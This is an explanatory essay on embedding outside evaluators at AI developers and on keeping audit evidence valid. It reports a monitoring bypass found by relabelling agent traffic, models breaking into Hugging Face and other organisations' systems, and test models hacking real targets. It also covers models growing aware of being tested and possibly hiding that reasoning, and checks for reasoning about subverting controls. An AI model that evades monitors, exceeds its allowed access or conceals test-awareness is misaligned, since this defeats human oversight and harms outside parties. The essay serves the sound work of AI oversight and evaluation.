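Embedded evaluators work inside a developer's offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The employee could relabel an agent's traffic and bypass the monitoring by changing one setting. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a test through the public interface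 would almost certainly have missed it.

In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host such evaluators. Charnock, Williams and colleagues, whose paper comes from the research organisation GovAI, set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator must settle, and recommend an answer to each:

| Question | Recommended answer |
|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, and whether models behave as intended |
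| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously |
| What prompts a targeted investigation? | A serious incident or a major change |
| Which terms apply? | Terms agreed beforehand on access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every three months |
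| Who hears about unresolved problems? | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government |

Other industries already have permanent inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present. But inspectors who share an office with a company for years may come to share its views. GovAI's paper suggests having colleagues from outside the company periodically review the inspectors' findings.

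Continuous access also helps with requirements on slow processes. Someone who visits for three weeks can check that a company has a procedure for fixing flaws in its monitors, but may leave before anyone has used it.

### What the evaluators asked for and what they got

More than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. Four days later, OpenAI published seven principles of its own, including time to fix problems before evaluators make them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

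OpenAI's first assessments began to take shape in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives enough detail to compare one of them with the letter:

| The letter's condition | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and no payment depends on their findings | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends |
| Developers bring in several organisations with different expertise | Four organisations take part in OpenAI's programme |
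| Evaluators publish their findings, with redactions only for critical interests such as security | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Developers can't retaliate over unflattering findings | The announcement doesn't mention this |
| Evaluators have the access of senior staff who do similar work | Transluce sees selected models, tests and records for six weeks, and says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access |

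The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most, because the public can't test those models. Transluce will examine at least one of them. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, so someone outside the company's management will see them. Transluce can also report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report that it declined.

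Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. With this level of access, the programme falls short of what the chief executive promised, as Mowshowitz argues, but it still covers matters that outsiders have rarely examined, such as OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which METR plans to assess.

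Independence is also difficult to define. The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard for outside evaluations, as an example of suitable terms. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also can't stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose future access if they write a harsh report. A rule against pending job offers would be easy to write and verify. Fear of losing access is harder to remove while developers choose their own evaluators, though a long contract that the developer can't cancel over an unwelcome finding would help.

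GovAI's paper warns that excluding everyone with past ties to an AI company from checking the evidence would be impractical because so few people have the expertise. A waiting period is a reasonable compromise. For example, some senior US bank examiners must wait one year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

### Access is not evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) describes a problem that better access terms won't solve. An evaluator's access shows only that the developer granted it. To provide evidence for a requirement, the evaluator has to test a specific claim in a way that could show it to be false, and report the result.

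METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their access was unusually deep, but these limits weakened the conclusions they could draw.

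Apollo's project starts from claims, including that OpenAI would be able to detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls. Apollo could check this with planted examples, like the sabotage attempts described earlier. Another claim, that training didn't encourage subversion, has no equivalent test, because a search for rewards that encourage it may miss some. If a report listed both claims as "assessed", a reader would think the evidence for them was equally strong.

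### Why a gate at release can come too late

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* described three ways a model could harm the public before anyone outside the company uses it. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, or the model could pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. Testing a car before it is sold protects buyers and other road users because a car in the factory endangers hardly anyone outside it, but a powerful AI model can endanger outsiders while it is still in the laboratory.

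A model's weights can be stolen as long as they exist, even if the company has stopped using the model. Security requirements therefore have to hold by the time training produces weights worth stealing. Tests for dangerous abilities should come before widespread use by staff, as METR recommends, and controls on a model's internet access have to work before training that lets it use tools.

METR still considers tests before release necessary, because they can prevent many harms from outside users, but it argues against treating an unreleased model as safe. The incidents of summer 2026 support this argument. One was OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorised access to systems at three organisations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version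 couldn't have caught the Hugging Face intrusion.

Late tests can also miss behaviour that was visible earlier. While OpenAI was training its o3 model, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. If a model later learns to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning, the released version may look better than one saved halfway through training. Evaluators who can compare several saved versions might notice a problem that grew and then seemed to vanish.

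The UK's AI Security Institute now takes a similar view. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The institute wants to help developers establish technical practices and controls that could later become formal standards, but it isn't trying to impose requirements.

The drawback of earlier gates is that developers would have to stop and test models they may never release. Before training starts, there is also no model to test, so the requirements have to apply to its surroundings, such as the network restrictions and the monitors. OpenAI's staged reviews follow this logic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) isn't tied to a release date. It assesses whole companies, including their most capable internal models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated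 periodically.

### When the test itself reaches outsiders

A realistic hacking test gives the model an attacker's tools, which it may use against a real target. This happened in testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, and the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments before resuming most of its work around 1 October.

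A rule could limit the test computer to the addresses on a written list, and an outside checker could verify this by trying to reach others. Another verifiable rule is that a staged attempt to leave the test network must set off an alarm within, for example, one minute, and the person on duty must stop the run within five minutes. These requirements apply to the evaluator, so a developer that sends its model to an outside laboratory should ask the laboratory for the same evidence.

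Containment makes the test less realistic. The institute had originally allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. A model that can't look up a software manual or download a tool may fail at tasks it could complete in deployment, so its score is no longer good evidence of a capability ceiling.

Evaluators can estimate the loss with a model they tested before the rules changed. If that model broke into 40 of 100 practice networks with the internet and 31 without it (again, invented numbers), they could add 9 to a new model's contained score. A stronger model might make better use of the internet, so 9 could be too small. Evaluators could also restore some realism by supplying copies of useful websites, but a model may recognise an artificial internet and behave differently.

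### Which changes should void the evidence?

An audit can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically if any of them stops being true.

Aircraft makers handle change through configuration control. They keep a record of every approved part and software version. Before anyone changes one, engineers trace which requirements the change could affect, repeat the relevant tests and get approval. US rules class a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength or reliability. Every other change is major, and the manufacturer must submit evidence that the altered design still meets the rules.

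This works because engineers can usually tell what a part affects. A new seat cover may change how a cabin fire spreads, but it won't weaken the wing. A neural network has no such boundaries, and further training meant to improve its legal writing could also alter how it responds to a jailbreak. The software around the model is easier to trace. GovAI's paper lists events that may invalidate an earlier assessment, including new tools, more computing time per answer, changed permissions and the failure of a safeguard. Applied to the kinds of evidence that a developer might hold, they give rules like these:

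| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | All tests of the model's abilities and behaviour | Drills that test how fast staff respond |
| A new tool or permission | Tests of what the model can do, and of safeguards, without that tool | Tests of its factual knowledge without tools |
| More computing time per answer | Capability ceilings | Spending limits enforced outside the model |
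| A more sensitive filter | Refusal rates, and drills with fewer alerts | Ability tests with the filter off |
| A new jailbreak that appears online | Tests of safeguards | Ability tests with safeguards off |

In the last row the product hasn't changed, so a record of versions alone wouldn't show that the evidence is out of date.

Repeating every test after every update would be expensive. US medical regulators offer an alternative by letting the maker of an AI device agree with them beforehand on the changes it plans to make and the tests each must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. An AI developer could similarly agree that a weekly update needs only a fixed set of quick tests, provided that the update adds no tools and no score moves by more than a stated amount. Any update outside those limits would need a full assessment.

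### Equal scores, new tools

Under the EU's Code, a developer can judge, for each systemic risk, whether a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, usually one that has already been through the full assessment. If the new model qualifies, the developer can reuse some of the earlier work and doesn't need to bring in outside evaluators again for that risk.

The new model has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences. The model must also have no known difference from the reference model in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

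For example, a chatbot might break into 24 of 100 practice networks. The developer's next model also breaks into 24 in the same test, but customers will be able to let it run programs, browse the internet and work unattended overnight. The new model meets the condition on benchmark scores but should fail the other two for cyberattacks, because the developer knows about the new tools and can easily foresee an attack that uses them. If the developer repeated the test with the tools switched on, the model might break into 41 networks, which would put it in a higher risk tier under the system described earlier.

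The rule gives the right answer here only because of the two conditions that rest on the developer's judgement. A developer in a hurry could decide that the tools create no materially different scenario, and the equal scores would make that look reasonable. The shortcut would then remove the outside evaluators who might have objected. The word "known" is also a problem, because a developer that never tests the model with its new tools won't know how much they add.

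Two additions would make the rule easier to verify. The first would require developers to run the benchmarks in the configuration that customers will get, with every tool available, and compare the result with the reference model's. The second would require them to list every new tool and permission, and would rule out the shortcut for cyberattack risk if the list includes running programs or using the internet unattended. This would sometimes force a full assessment of a harmless update, but two checkers could agree on whether the rule applied.

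### Watching the model after release

Even a complete record of planned changes doesn't show what happens in use. Customers connect a model to new software, attackers share methods, and a hosting company may install the wrong version. Brundage and colleagues propose combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with reviews after major events and constant automated checks of the running system.

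A simple automated check is to send the live product the same 500 test requests every day. If it normally fails on 2% of them, it will average ten failures a day. An alarm set at 21 failures would go off by chance only about once in two years, assuming that failures are independent. If an update raised the failure rate to 5%, the alarm would have about an 80% chance of going off on the first day. As with other tests, the requests have to stay secret.

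Fixed test requests don't reveal new kinds of misuse, so developers also need to look at real conversations. GovAI's paper describes a method in which AI graders read many of these conversations and people inspect a small sample. The graders can miss anything they weren't told to look for, and customers may object to the loss of privacy.

Monitoring is useful only if the result can change what the developer does. A requirement should name the finding that would trigger a new assessment, the person who decides, and the restrictions that apply in the meantime. A developer can't impose such restrictions on a model whose weights it has published, so the evidence for such a release has to cover the tools and further training that other people could reasonably add later.
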